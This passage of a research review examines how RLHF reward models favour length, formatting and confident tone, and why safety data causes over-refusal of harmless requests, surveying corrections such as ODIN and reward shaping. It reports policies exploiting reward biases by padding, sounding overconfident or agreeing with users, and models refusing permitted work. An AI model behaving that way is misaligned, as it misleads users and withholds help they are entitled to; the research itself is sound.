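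This silence affects how much readers rely on an answer. In another of the paper's experiments, people saw the opening of an AI system's answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with strengtheners, but relied on answers with weakeners only about 10% of the time. A policy can therefore sound more confident just by dropping its weakeners.

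Zhou and colleagues also had people play fifty rounds with feedback. In one version, the system sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first twenty rounds. Players made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% afterwards, even though the system's wording was reliable by then. When the system instead sounded unsure about five correct answers, players did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. Overconfidence seems to do more lasting damage, although each version had only 25 participants.

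The reward model's bias does not always shape the policy's directly. Leng and colleagues found that, on common-sense questions, published models trained with PPO or DPO put most of their confidence scores near the top of a ten-point scale, while the versions from before preference training spread their scores more widely. In the researchers' own standard PPO runs, the scores became less reliable even though no training prompt asked for one. The policy must have learned something else that affected its scores, perhaps a more assertive style. When the training prompts did ask for scores, using a corrected reward model gave better-calibrated policies than using the original, so the reward model's bias matters at least in that setting.

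Preference training doesn't always raise confidence. In one experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a three-billion-parameter policy's stated confidence did not change after GRPO training with a recent reward model. It rose only when the researchers added a length penalty. The starting model was already a tuned assistant, so earlier training may have produced most of the possible increase.

### Vagueness in a confident tone

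Penalizing stated uncertainty does not necessarily discourage vagueness. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models chose vague answers more often than people did. InstructGPT's pumpkin answer begins by flatly asserting that nobody can predict the result. In another example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, someone asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT attributes several theories to "some experts", then concludes that it is up to the individual. Neither answer gives a rater many specific claims to check.

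OpenAI told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest recognition of the limits of one's knowledge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that the model may hedge because this instruction led labellers to reward hedged answers, and the reward model learned to do the same. If so, the labellers followed their instructions and the reward model learned correctly from their ratings, so the fault was a misspecified reward. The researchers did not test this explanation. They attribute the acceptance of false premises, as in the sock answer, to poor generalization, because few training prompts contained a false premise.

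The apparent conflict between these labellers and the raters in Zhou and colleagues' datasets may come from different instructions, different kinds of hedge, or both. A rater can dislike "I'm not sure" but still reward an answer that seems balanced because it covers several possibilities.

### Why early chatbots disclaimed and refused

In 2023, Llama 2 Chat became notorious for refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process, which just means stopping a program. Researchers have blamed such refusals on the safety data, on developers' policies and on overoptimization.

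Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that an earlier assistant built at their company, Anthropic, often refused to answer controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers who rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. For a new assistant, they replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments based on written principles, and the new assistant explained its objections instead of evading.

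Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put more weight on overoptimization. They argue that the reward model gives too much credit to phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, and the optimizer exploits this. Their position paper has no experiment, but *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) offers some evidence. One of its models performed best around training step 250 and then became somewhat evasive, which the researchers call a clear sign of over-training. A second model, whose reward model had also learned from helpfulness data, avoided the problem. More optimization therefore led to evasiveness only when the reward model had no training examples showing that unhelpful answers are bad.

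Lambert's *Lecture 9* lists stock phrases and over-refusals among the signs of overoptimization. But he attributes the refusals largely to an overly cautious period when safety was one of the few things developers could reliably steer with RLHF, and says the problem quickly faded as a story. Since developers kept using RLHF, this counts against the idea that the method inevitably produces over-refusals. It doesn't show whether better policies or better data solved the problem, because developers could change both.

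Recent experiments show that neither a reward model nor overoptimization is necessary. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models to imitate answers to 1,024 ordinary requests and refusals of 256 harmful ones. They varied only the form of the refusals, then tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a good photo. The table shows how often two of the models answered these questions and how often they complied with one set of harmful requests.

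| Refusals in the training data | Harmless, Llama | Harmless, Mistral | Harmful, Llama | Harmful, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 40% | 52% | 2% | 0% |
| Reason, then apology | 56% | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Apology only | 46% | 55% | 2% | 1% |
| Reason only | 65% | 76% | 6% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 75% | 84% | 5% | 8% |

Removing the apology made the models much more likely to answer harmless questions, but they also gave a few more harmful answers. Kim and Kim conclude that a boilerplate apology makes models rely on superficial cues. This seems plausible because the same sentence follows hundreds of different requests, so a model can learn to produce it from whatever wording those requests share. To give a reason specific to the request, a model has to identify what is wrong with the request.

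Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the cues directly. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary instructions, with 80% of the weight, it still refused 71%. The refusal rate fell to 45% when GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions so loosely that they lost much of the original wording and detail. This decline is good evidence that the refusals depended on similarity to the training requests.

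*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that training a model to refuse toxic prompts strongly affected its responses to prompts that only seemed toxic.

The roughly 22,000 ordinary instructions were a poor remedy because they rarely resembled the harmful requests. In one of Xue and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained with them refused 96% of school mathematics problems. When trained with only 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones, it refused 1%, though it also complied with more harmful requests. These harmless requests contained the same cues as the harmful ones but required a different response, much like distinguishing levels in a maze.

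On this evidence, safety data is the best-supported explanation for over-refusal. It can cause over-refusal through imitation alone, and changing it has large effects. Overoptimization can make evasiveness worse, and developers' policies help shape the data. The evidence is weaker for disclaimers added to complete answers, because most of these experiments measured refusals.

### Telling calibrated hedges from stylistic ones

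A calibrated hedge varies in strength with the answer's chance of being right, while a stylistic hedge does not. Leng and colleagues use two standard measures of confidence. The first is expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Researchers sort N answers into groups by stated confidence. Group b contains n_b answers, acc(b) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(b) is their average stated confidence. The calibration error is zero if acc(b) equals conf(b) in every group. For example, answers given with 70% confidence must be right 70% of the time.

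A model can have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence is uninformative. If it ends every answer with "I'm 90% sure" and is right 90% of the time, its error is zero, but readers can't use the phrase to tell which answers to doubt. The other measure, AUC (area under the curve), detects this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model with the fixed phrase gets 0.5, the same as chance. Leng and colleagues found that standard PPO raised the calibration error and lowered the AUC, so the policy's confidence scores became less informative as well as less accurate.

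AUC also works for verbal expressions of confidence, because it only requires that they be ranked. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 20% of answers contained strengtheners, and 53% of those answers were correct. Weakeners appeared in 14% of answers, of which 32% were correct. The AUC for these two groups alone is about 0.6, so the chatbots' markers were poor guides to correctness but carried some information about it.

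Some of that 0.6 could come from differences between subjects. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that uncertainty markers are more frequent in some domains of training text than in others, and argues that models probably reproduce this variation. Suppose a model hedges every medical answer and no geography answer. If it makes more mistakes in medicine, its AUC will be above 0.5 even though its hedges don't separate correct medical answers from incorrect ones. A fair test must compare answers within one subject, preferably at similar difficulty.

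The prompt also affects what a study measures. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instructs models to hedge precisely, with at most one marker per sentence, which makes the markers easy to extract. This tests what a model can do on request. To measure habits, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses natural questions and forbids prompts that tell the model to sound certain. It compares contested topics, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation, with settled ones, and detects hedges and disclaimers separately. This approach is useful for questions without an answer key, though whether a topic is contested only roughly indicates how likely a model is to be wrong.

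A similar test applies to rewards. Fein and colleagues propose that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Suppose it gives these 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 points. If the policy's answer has probability p of being right, a direct answer earns p points on average and a hedged one earns

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

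Hedging earns more expected reward than answering directly when p is below 0.6, so training on this reward encourages hedging only when the policy is fairly likely to be wrong. If the reward model scores the direct version higher whether the answer is right or wrong, as those in Fein and colleagues' tests generally did, hedging lowers the expected reward at every value of p.

Fein and colleagues checked whether each of those reward models gave higher scores to confident labels on questions where it could identify the correct answer. The correlation was close to zero for the oldest model but ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 for the others. A reward model can thus have a general bias towards confidence and still favour confidence more strongly where it is justified.

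### Reasoning models without preference labels

Training on checkable answers creates different incentives. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, "I think it's 12" and "It's 12" earn the same amount, so the model may keep the style it learned in earlier training. "I don't know" always earns 0, and even a wild guess earns more on average, so the reward discourages abstaining.

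Words such as "wait" or "maybe" in the reasoning before the answer are a separate matter, because they can introduce a check that catches a mistake. If they do, training would make them more common even though the reward doesn't score them directly. A model might then keep using them on easy questions with no mistake to find, just as agents in Keys and Chests collected more keys than they could use. Researchers could measure whether the words predict errors among questions on the same subject, and whether removing the checks lowers accuracy. Many developers combine rewards for checkable answers with preference rewards, so the results would be easiest to interpret for models trained only on checkable answers.

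### Which habits resemble the mouse's

The evidence suggests that hedging is not a single surface proxy, since one bias in the reward would push all its forms in the same direction. Reward models usually penalize stated uncertainty but can favour vagueness, and over-refusal can arise without any reward model. A count of hedging words could stay constant while a model replaced useful statements of doubt with vague generalities.

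A policy that drops its weakeners scores well on the reward model, so by the footnote's test the reward is misspecified, and the loss of stated uncertainty is mostly unlike the mouse's behaviour. The mouse's kind of error may have happened one stage earlier, when the reward model learned a strong penalty for expressed doubt from labels that only slightly disfavoured it. Vagueness could have the same origin, or it could come from instructions that raters followed faithfully.

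Over-refusal is the closest match to goal misgeneralization. The training examples correctly pair harmful requests with refusals, but those requests often contain wording that is harmless in itself, and the model learns to refuse harmless requests that share it. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a reward, so behavior learned by imitation can qualify. The requirement that the model have an attributable goal is harder to meet, because a model that gives the same apology to a request for help with a burglary and a harmless question about a balloon may be closer to a "device" in Langosco and colleagues' sense.

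## What happens when the bias is taken out of the reward

If a biased reward makes a policy pad its answers, correcting the reward should stop the padding. Attempts to fix length and formatting biases therefore also test what causes them. The results can be hard to interpret, because a correction may also remove something useful from the reward or introduce a new error.

### Changing the optimizer or the labels

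In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried four changes that left the reward model alone. They tripled β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.12. They rescaled rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. They swapped answers above a length limit for others in the same batch, so that training would not encourage long ones. And they adjusted the reward for length,

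R′ = R + (1 − len(y)/N) · σ

where N is the greatest length they wanted and σ is the running standard deviation of the reward. Answers shorter than N tokens get a bonus and longer ones a penalty.

They also trained policies on the reward models from their preference-data experiments, which used balanced labels, extra pairs that teach relevance, or low-confidence pairs only. The table shows mean length in tokens, with the win rate against standard PPO in brackets. A dash means they report no result, usually because the reward failed to rise during training.

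| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| None (standard PPO) | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescaled reward | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| No long answers | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| Balanced labels | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
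| Relevance pairs added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

Changes to the optimization often made answers much shorter, but never shorter than the starting model's, and none of the resulting policies beat standard PPO. The formula for the ideal policy suggests why a stronger KL penalty doesn't help more. It divides the whole reward by the penalty's weight, β, so a larger β weakens the incentive for useful content in the same proportion as the incentive for length. Rescaling the reward has a similar effect. The length penalty and the length limit target length specifically, but each made training fail on two of the three datasets. Singhal and colleagues take these failures as a sign of how much PPO depended on length.

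The balanced Stack labels gave a very different result. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the starting model's, and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. The starting model and optimizer were unchanged, so this is good evidence that the labels, through the reward model, caused the increase in length. A judge's bias toward long answers can't explain the win rate, since the winning answers were shorter. But the standard PPO answers on Stack reached the length cap, and some may have lost because they were cut off.

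The other reward models show that a lower correlation with length doesn't guarantee shorter answers. Adding relevance pairs lowered the correlation on all three datasets, yet the policy's answers hardly changed in length on Stack and got longer on RLCD. Balancing the RLCD labels barely changed the correlation but shortened the answers from 94 tokens to 82.

All these policies started from a model that had not yet been trained on the biased reward. The experiments therefore show what causes a policy to start padding its answers, but provide little evidence about whether a policy that already pads would stop if trained on a corrected reward.

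### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, or heads, that share the same network. One is for quality and the other for length:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + r_L(x, y)

The sum learns to predict the preference labels in the usual way. An extra term in the training loss,

|ρ(r_Q, len)| − ρ(r_L, len)

pushes the heads apart. Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of training answers. Minimizing the term drives the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the length head can account for those choices, so the quality head doesn't have to. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

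The researchers expected the language model judging their policies to favour long answers, so they trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's score against its average length, and compared the best scores at similar lengths. *ODIN* reports higher scores for policies trained on the quality head than for those trained on an ordinary reward model, with both PPO and a simpler algorithm. This held even when the ordinary policies were tuned more extensively, including with length penalties and caps on the reward. A length penalty helped, but less than the quality head did. As in the earlier experiments, a stronger KL penalty kept answers short but lowered scores.

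This again points to the reward as the cause, because the policy's optimizer needed no new restriction. But where longer answers really are better, the quality head's score may have to leave out part of what makes them better.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that a correlation captures only linear relationships. They use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another in any form. Their reward model is trained to maximize

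I(preference; answers) − λ · I(preference; b)

where b records, for example, whether the chosen answer is the longer one, and λ sets the weight on removing the bias. Neither quantity can be computed exactly, so the usual Bradley–Terry loss stands in for the first. For the second, a small classifier tries to guess b from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers, while the reward model learns a representation that makes guessing harder.

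The method removed almost all of a bias that the researchers had planted. Following Zhang and colleagues' procedure, they added pairs in which a bold or list-formatted answer always won. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data for bold text and 1.4% for lists. An ordinary reward model then chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the correction, both figures fell to about 52%.

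The natural length bias was harder to remove. The correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of any method Li and colleagues compared. The planted and natural biases were measured differently, and some of the remaining correlation may exist because longer answers are sometimes better. But we would expect this contrast if a planted bias is a separate addition to the reward while a natural one is mixed in with how the reward model scores quality.

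Li and colleagues also point out that the chosen texts in their training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens compared with 707, counting the prompt). They conclude that the standard training objective itself tends to make models favor longer answers. The averages don't quite establish this, because a few very long rejected answers could produce them even if the longer answer was chosen in most comparisons.

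The policy changed visibly even though the correlation changed only slightly. Answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline, and the average score on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following rose from 62.8 to 66.2. A plain length penalty lowered the average score to 61.4, but raised it slightly with a different starting model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the training data instead, using counterfactual data augmentation. For each of their five features, they added pairs in which an answer rewritten to exaggerate the feature is always labeled as the rejected one. Fine-tuning on these pairs cut the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but reduced miscalibration by only about a sixth, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed competitive.

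The corrected models chose answers with the exaggerated features about as often as people did, or at least came much closer than before, but they still frequently disagreed with people about which ones to choose. Part of this disagreement is noise, since the human judges barely agreed with each other about length. The added labels also teach a blanket rule that the padded version loses, so the model learns to avoid padding but not to recognize when extra detail helps. A blanket rule against lists is usually wrong, because people chose the list in about nine pairs out of ten.

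### Biases that yield to a simple fix

Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model without retraining it, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that reflects padding, the researchers averaged it over padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems and subtracted the average over concise correct ones. Scaling the result to a unit vector gives a direction, p. They then replaced h with

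h − α(p · h)p

which, when α is 1, removes whatever part of h lies along p. The rest of the network stays as it was.

On the mathematics problems, this narrowed the gap between accuracy on padded and concise solutions without hurting accuracy on the concise ones. The direction also transferred to RewardBench 2, a newer and broader test, where the oldest reward model's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a newer model that had penalized long solutions too heavily, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. The two models had opposite faults, so their correlations should move in opposite directions if p represents padding. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a percentage point.

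A similar edit reduced the penalty for stated uncertainty. Afterwards, every reward model scored the direct answer higher on questions it judged correctly and the hedged answer higher on those it got wrong. The models evidently had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general penalty on hedging had been masking it. The description "a sound judgment plus one isolated flaw" fits this case fairly well.

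It fits less well for the "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels. Removing the confidence directions from one Skywork model raised the correlation between its preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another Skywork model, removing the directions completely lowered this correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing them at half strength left it about the same. That model's directions apparently contained useful information as well as bias.

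The edit did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Editing out this tendency also made them less likely to agree when the user was right, or did other harm. A reward model can't simply ignore the user's opinion, because that opinion is often correct.

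Fein and colleagues also count sensitivity to the style of particular language models among the resistant biases. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under that model compared with the median of the others, and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A policy could therefore gain reward by imitating a language model whose correlation is positive. The correlations don't show that style alone earned the extra reward, since an answer typical of a strong model may also be better.

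### When correcting one bias shifts another

Removing a preference for length may leave a policy with other ways to earn undeserved reward. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three researchers with Fein and colleagues' paper, uses its title as the name for cases where correcting one bias changes another surface feature of the policy's answers without improving them.

The main experiment is the one mentioned earlier, in which a length penalty raised a policy's stated confidence. The researchers ran GRPO with the reward

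r(x, y) − λ · (tokens/100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. From the weakest to the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, so the penalty did its job. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less informative, with its AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, which suggests that the policy still had its knowledge but used it less well when it had to write its own answer.

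Without the penalty, accuracy on TriviaQA and confidence both stayed where they started. The penalty therefore caused the damage, but this doesn't show that the policy had found a second bias in the reward model. At the strongest setting, cutting ten tokens adds 0.8 points to the reward, which under the Bradley–Terry formula turns an even choice into a 69% preference for the shorter answer. Fein and colleagues had tested the same reward model and found that it already tended to penalize long solutions. So the penalty probably added a bias towards short answers instead of removing one towards long answers. Qualifications and explanations use tokens, so a policy penalized for length might drop them even if the reward model had no preference for confidence.

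The paper includes a simplified mathematical case that shows how such side effects arise. Suppose an answer has three features, say length, confidence and quality, and the reward adds them up with equal weight. The reference model's answers follow a normal distribution, with covariance Σ₁₂ between length and confidence and Σ₁₃ between length and quality. (A covariance is positive if two features tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.) Removing length from the reward changes the ideal policy's average confidence and average quality by

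−Σ₁₂/β and −Σ₁₃/β

The correction makes the policy more confident if its longer answers tend to be less confident, and worse if its longer answers tend to be better. Both changes depend on which features are correlated in the policy's own answers, so a test on a fixed set of other answers can miss them completely. The researchers prove that no score computed only from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one.

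Neither expression includes the reward's weight on confidence, so in this model confidence can shift even when that weight is zero. The paper's definition of redirection also counts any change in another surface feature, including a welcome decrease. A shift alone is therefore weak evidence of other flaws in a reward model.

Models may substitute flattery for length when length is penalised, but the evidence so far is indirect. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. Pressure to be brief could therefore favour flattery. In the GRPO experiment, however, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the policy gave in to the user.

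A correction published by Huang and colleagues illustrates the problem with testing on fixed answers. It estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that trend. *Reward Bias Substitution* applied it to five reward models and found that the average size of the correlation between reward and length on general instructions fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, while a policy improves its reward by choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers. On school mathematics, all five ended up favouring longer ones, and for one model, picking the highest-scoring of many answers became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

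The same paper surveys 30 published corrections and finds that none has enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. Five reduced the quality of the policy's answers in at least one setting. Another twelve improved quality, but their evaluations tracked too few other features. The remaining 13 were evaluated without measuring the quality of the policy's answers.

### One flaw or a poor grasp of quality

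If a reward model measured quality well and only added a bonus for length, subtracting that bonus would leave an accurate measure of quality. A policy trained on the corrected reward would become more concise and more useful. The balanced Stack labels and the edit for stated uncertainty came close to this.

If the reward model tracks quality only loosely and scores answers largely by several surface features that usually accompany quality, subtracting the bonus for length gives the other features more influence over which answer wins. The reward model may choose padded answers less often but still identify the good ones poorly. The WebGPT labels fit this description, since balancing them left a reward model barely better than chance. So do Bharadwaj and colleagues' models, whose skew improved much more than their agreement with people.

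The GRPO experiment adds limited support to this case. Whatever first pushed the policy towards confident, less accurate answers, the reward model did not penalize them enough to prevent a 15-point drop in accuracy. Either the reward model tracks factual quality poorly, or the length penalty outweighed it. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the experiment after applying Fein and colleagues' edit for uncertainty to the reward model. The reward model's own bias would be the likely cause if confidence no longer rose, and the length penalty would be if confidence rose just as much.

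## Why crude features win in a model that already has richer ones

The maze agents started with no concept of cheese, so it isn't surprising that some of them learned to find a corner instead. But a pretrained language model can usually tell a relevant answer from an irrelevant one before preference training begins, and often a correct answer from a wrong one. In a seminar talk, Warstadt (2023) summarized experiments in which the training sentences fit both a superficial rule and a grammatical one. Networks trained from scratch usually adopted the superficial rule, and pretrained networks the grammatical one.

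Pretrained models still take shortcuts, though. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a well-known failure of BERT, an early pretrained language model. After training to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with such an overlap really were implications. BERT relied on this overlap even though its internal representations contained better information, from which a simple classifier could work out who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy.

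A reward model that favours length may be doing the same thing. Part of the explanation is statistical and would apply even to an ideal learner.

### How accurate labels can produce a length preference

Suppose that labels depend only on an answer's quality, Q, and that raters never make mistakes. The reward model has only a noisy measure of quality, M = Q + error, but an exact measure of the answer's length, L. Quality, length and the error each have a variance of 1. The error is unrelated to quality or length, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality.

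The best linear prediction of quality is a·M + b·L, where the weights a and b minimize the average squared error. They solve

2a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + b = 0.5

Each equation makes the prediction's errors uncorrelated with one of the two inputs. The solution is a = 3/7 (about 0.43) and b = 2/7 (about 0.29). Anyone who knew Q would give length a weight of zero. The reward model gives it a positive weight because, among answers with the same noisy reading of quality, longer ones are better on average.

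Ignoring length would make the reward model less accurate on this data, raising its average squared error from 0.43 to 0.50. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimates of the same two weights more precise. The preference for length becomes a problem when a policy starts to pad its answers, because adding one standard deviation of length without improving an answer raises its predicted quality by 0.29.

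For an error variance v and a correlation c between length and quality, the weights are

a = (1 − c²)/(1 + v − c²)

b = vc/(1 + v − c²)

With v at 3 and c still at 0.5, length gets a weight of 0.40, twice the weight of the quality reading. With v at 0.25, length gets only 0.125 and the reading gets 0.75. Length's weight is zero only if the reading is perfect or length is uncorrelated with quality.

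Real reward models are nonlinear and learn from choices between answers, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Some of the earlier evidence fits it. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained had almost no confidence on most training pairs, as expected if they detected quality poorly. The oldest reward model that Fein and colleagues tested performed at chance on concise solutions and was also the one that favoured padding, but the curation of the newer models' training data may explain that difference instead.

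The same arithmetic applies to a hurried rater, who also judges quality with some error but sees length at a glance. The labels themselves then favour length, and the reward model adds its own bias towards length.

### Reliance beyond the optimum

Some reliance on a correlated cue is optimal, so a test for bias has to measure the excess reliance. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by comparing trained networks with the best possible classifier. Their artificial data had a core feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was usually less reliable. They made the shortcut more "available", or easier to extract, by enlarging it in the input, in some experiments to 64 times the size of the core feature.

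Linear models relied on the shortcut about as much as they should. Networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so even more. When the shortcut was available enough, networks preferred it even though it was less reliable than the other feature. When the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, an image classifier also relied too heavily on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less reliable.

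Reward models are deep and nonlinear, so they may also give length more weight than the statistics justify. Hermann and colleagues' experiments don't show how large the excess would be, because their classifiers were much simpler than language models. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measures of a feature's reliability and availability for realistic datasets, basing availability on how quickly a network would learn to predict the feature. Researchers could use such measures to compare length with correctness in preference data.

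### Which features pretrained models adopt

Lovering and colleagues tested whether the ease of extracting a feature predicts what a pretrained model will learn. They measured ease by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate which examples have the feature, given the model's representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately needs few bits.

They then trained models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 datasets. In each, a grammatical rule always gave the right label, and in most, a spurious feature initially did too. In some datasets, for example, the grammatical sentences were also the longer ones. They replaced between 0% and 50% of the examples with ungrammatical sentences that had the spurious feature, and recorded how many of these a model needed before it followed the rule almost perfectly.

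Models needed fewer of these counterexamples when the grammatical rule was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was the easier feature, models often learned it without any counterexamples. Length was easy for BERT to extract, taking 28 to 94 bits in the four datasets that used it, compared with 183 to 443 for the grammatical rule.

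As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations don't establish that models adopt a feature because it is easy to extract. To establish that, researchers would have to make a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and see whether the model relied on it more.

The same pattern appears with PPO instead of supervised training. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive or negative tone. In one task, the reward favoured a positive tone if the prompt started with a rating above six out of ten. During training, the word "review" appeared before every high rating, so the policy could use the word instead of the number. It learned to ignore the word once 5% of training prompts combined it with a low rating. A task with an easier target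 feature needed 1% of such prompts, and one with a much harder feature needed 50%.

In these experiments, the reward was correct for every training prompt, so a policy that followed the word would have made the same kind of error as the mouse. This makes them closer to goal misgeneralization than the experiments on reward models. But the cues were in the prompts, not the answers, so the results concern when a policy produces a behaviour rather than how long its answers are. Cruz and colleagues also tested only one pair of features at a time and excluded runs that failed to learn the basic task.

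### What more pretraining changes

A model may represent a useful feature long before it tends to rely on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on sentences where a grammatical feature and a surface feature gave the same labels. For example, every sentence labeled positive might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and have "the" before "a".

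Most models could learn the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the labels. When a surface feature also predicted them, only the public version consistently showed a preference for grammar, and even it often chose the surface feature. Models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples to switch to grammar. Those pretrained on a billion words switched when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data, while those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%.

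Length was an exception, because most of the models followed the grammatical feature instead of sentence length, even without counterexamples. But they strongly preferred orthography, such as whether a sentence was in title case. So length is not always the easiest feature to use, despite the low description lengths for BERT. RoBERTa splits text into pieces of words, which makes words harder to count. A difference of a few words in a sentence is also far smaller than the differences in length between chatbot answers. Headings and bold text may be closer to title case, because their markers are visible in the characters.

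Larger models do not always rely less on biased features. *Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models generally relied less on them as pretraining data and model size increased. One of the exceptions was an answer-length cue, on which a larger version of RoBERTa did not follow the trend.

Pretraining can also supply a bad cue. *LEVI* (2024) illustrates this with a linear model that starts with a weight on an irrelevant feature. If that feature never appears in the fine-tuning data, training doesn't change the weight. A reward model could inherit a preference for lists or emojis this way. However, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained without any lists or bold text was almost neutral on lists, which is some evidence against a large inherited preference for them.

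### Why the policy changes its style so readily

These experiments mostly concern which cues a network learns to rely on. A policy trained on a biased reward has less to learn, because the reward model's training has already determined which cues are rewarded. Even a policy that could judge quality perfectly would get a higher reward by writing longer answers if the reward favoured them.

As with lists, the policy can already write both long and short answers, so preference training only has to change how often it writes each. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. That probability is close to zero for an answer that requires knowledge the model lacks, but it may already be quite high for a wordier version of a familiar answer.

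*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their chatbot versions one token at a time. A chatbot first wrote an answer by always choosing its most likely next token. The researchers then gave the pretrained model the same question and the answer up to each token, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chatbot chose next. For a Llama 2 model, 77.7% of the chatbot's tokens were also the pretrained model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three.

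The pretrained model would also have chosen most of the words that carried factual content. The largest changes were in tokens such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and in openings such as "Here are some" or "1.", which often led to a list. Differences were greatest early in an answer. Once a chatbot has written "1.", the pretrained model also tends to continue the list, so changing a single token can change the format of the whole answer.

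Lin and colleagues also produced much of this style without further training. They prompted pretrained models with instructions and three example answers, which affirmed the question, listed detailed points and ended with a summary that included disclaimers. The prompted models matched or outperformed some trained chatbots in the researchers' evaluation. The ability to write in this style evidently doesn't come from preference training.

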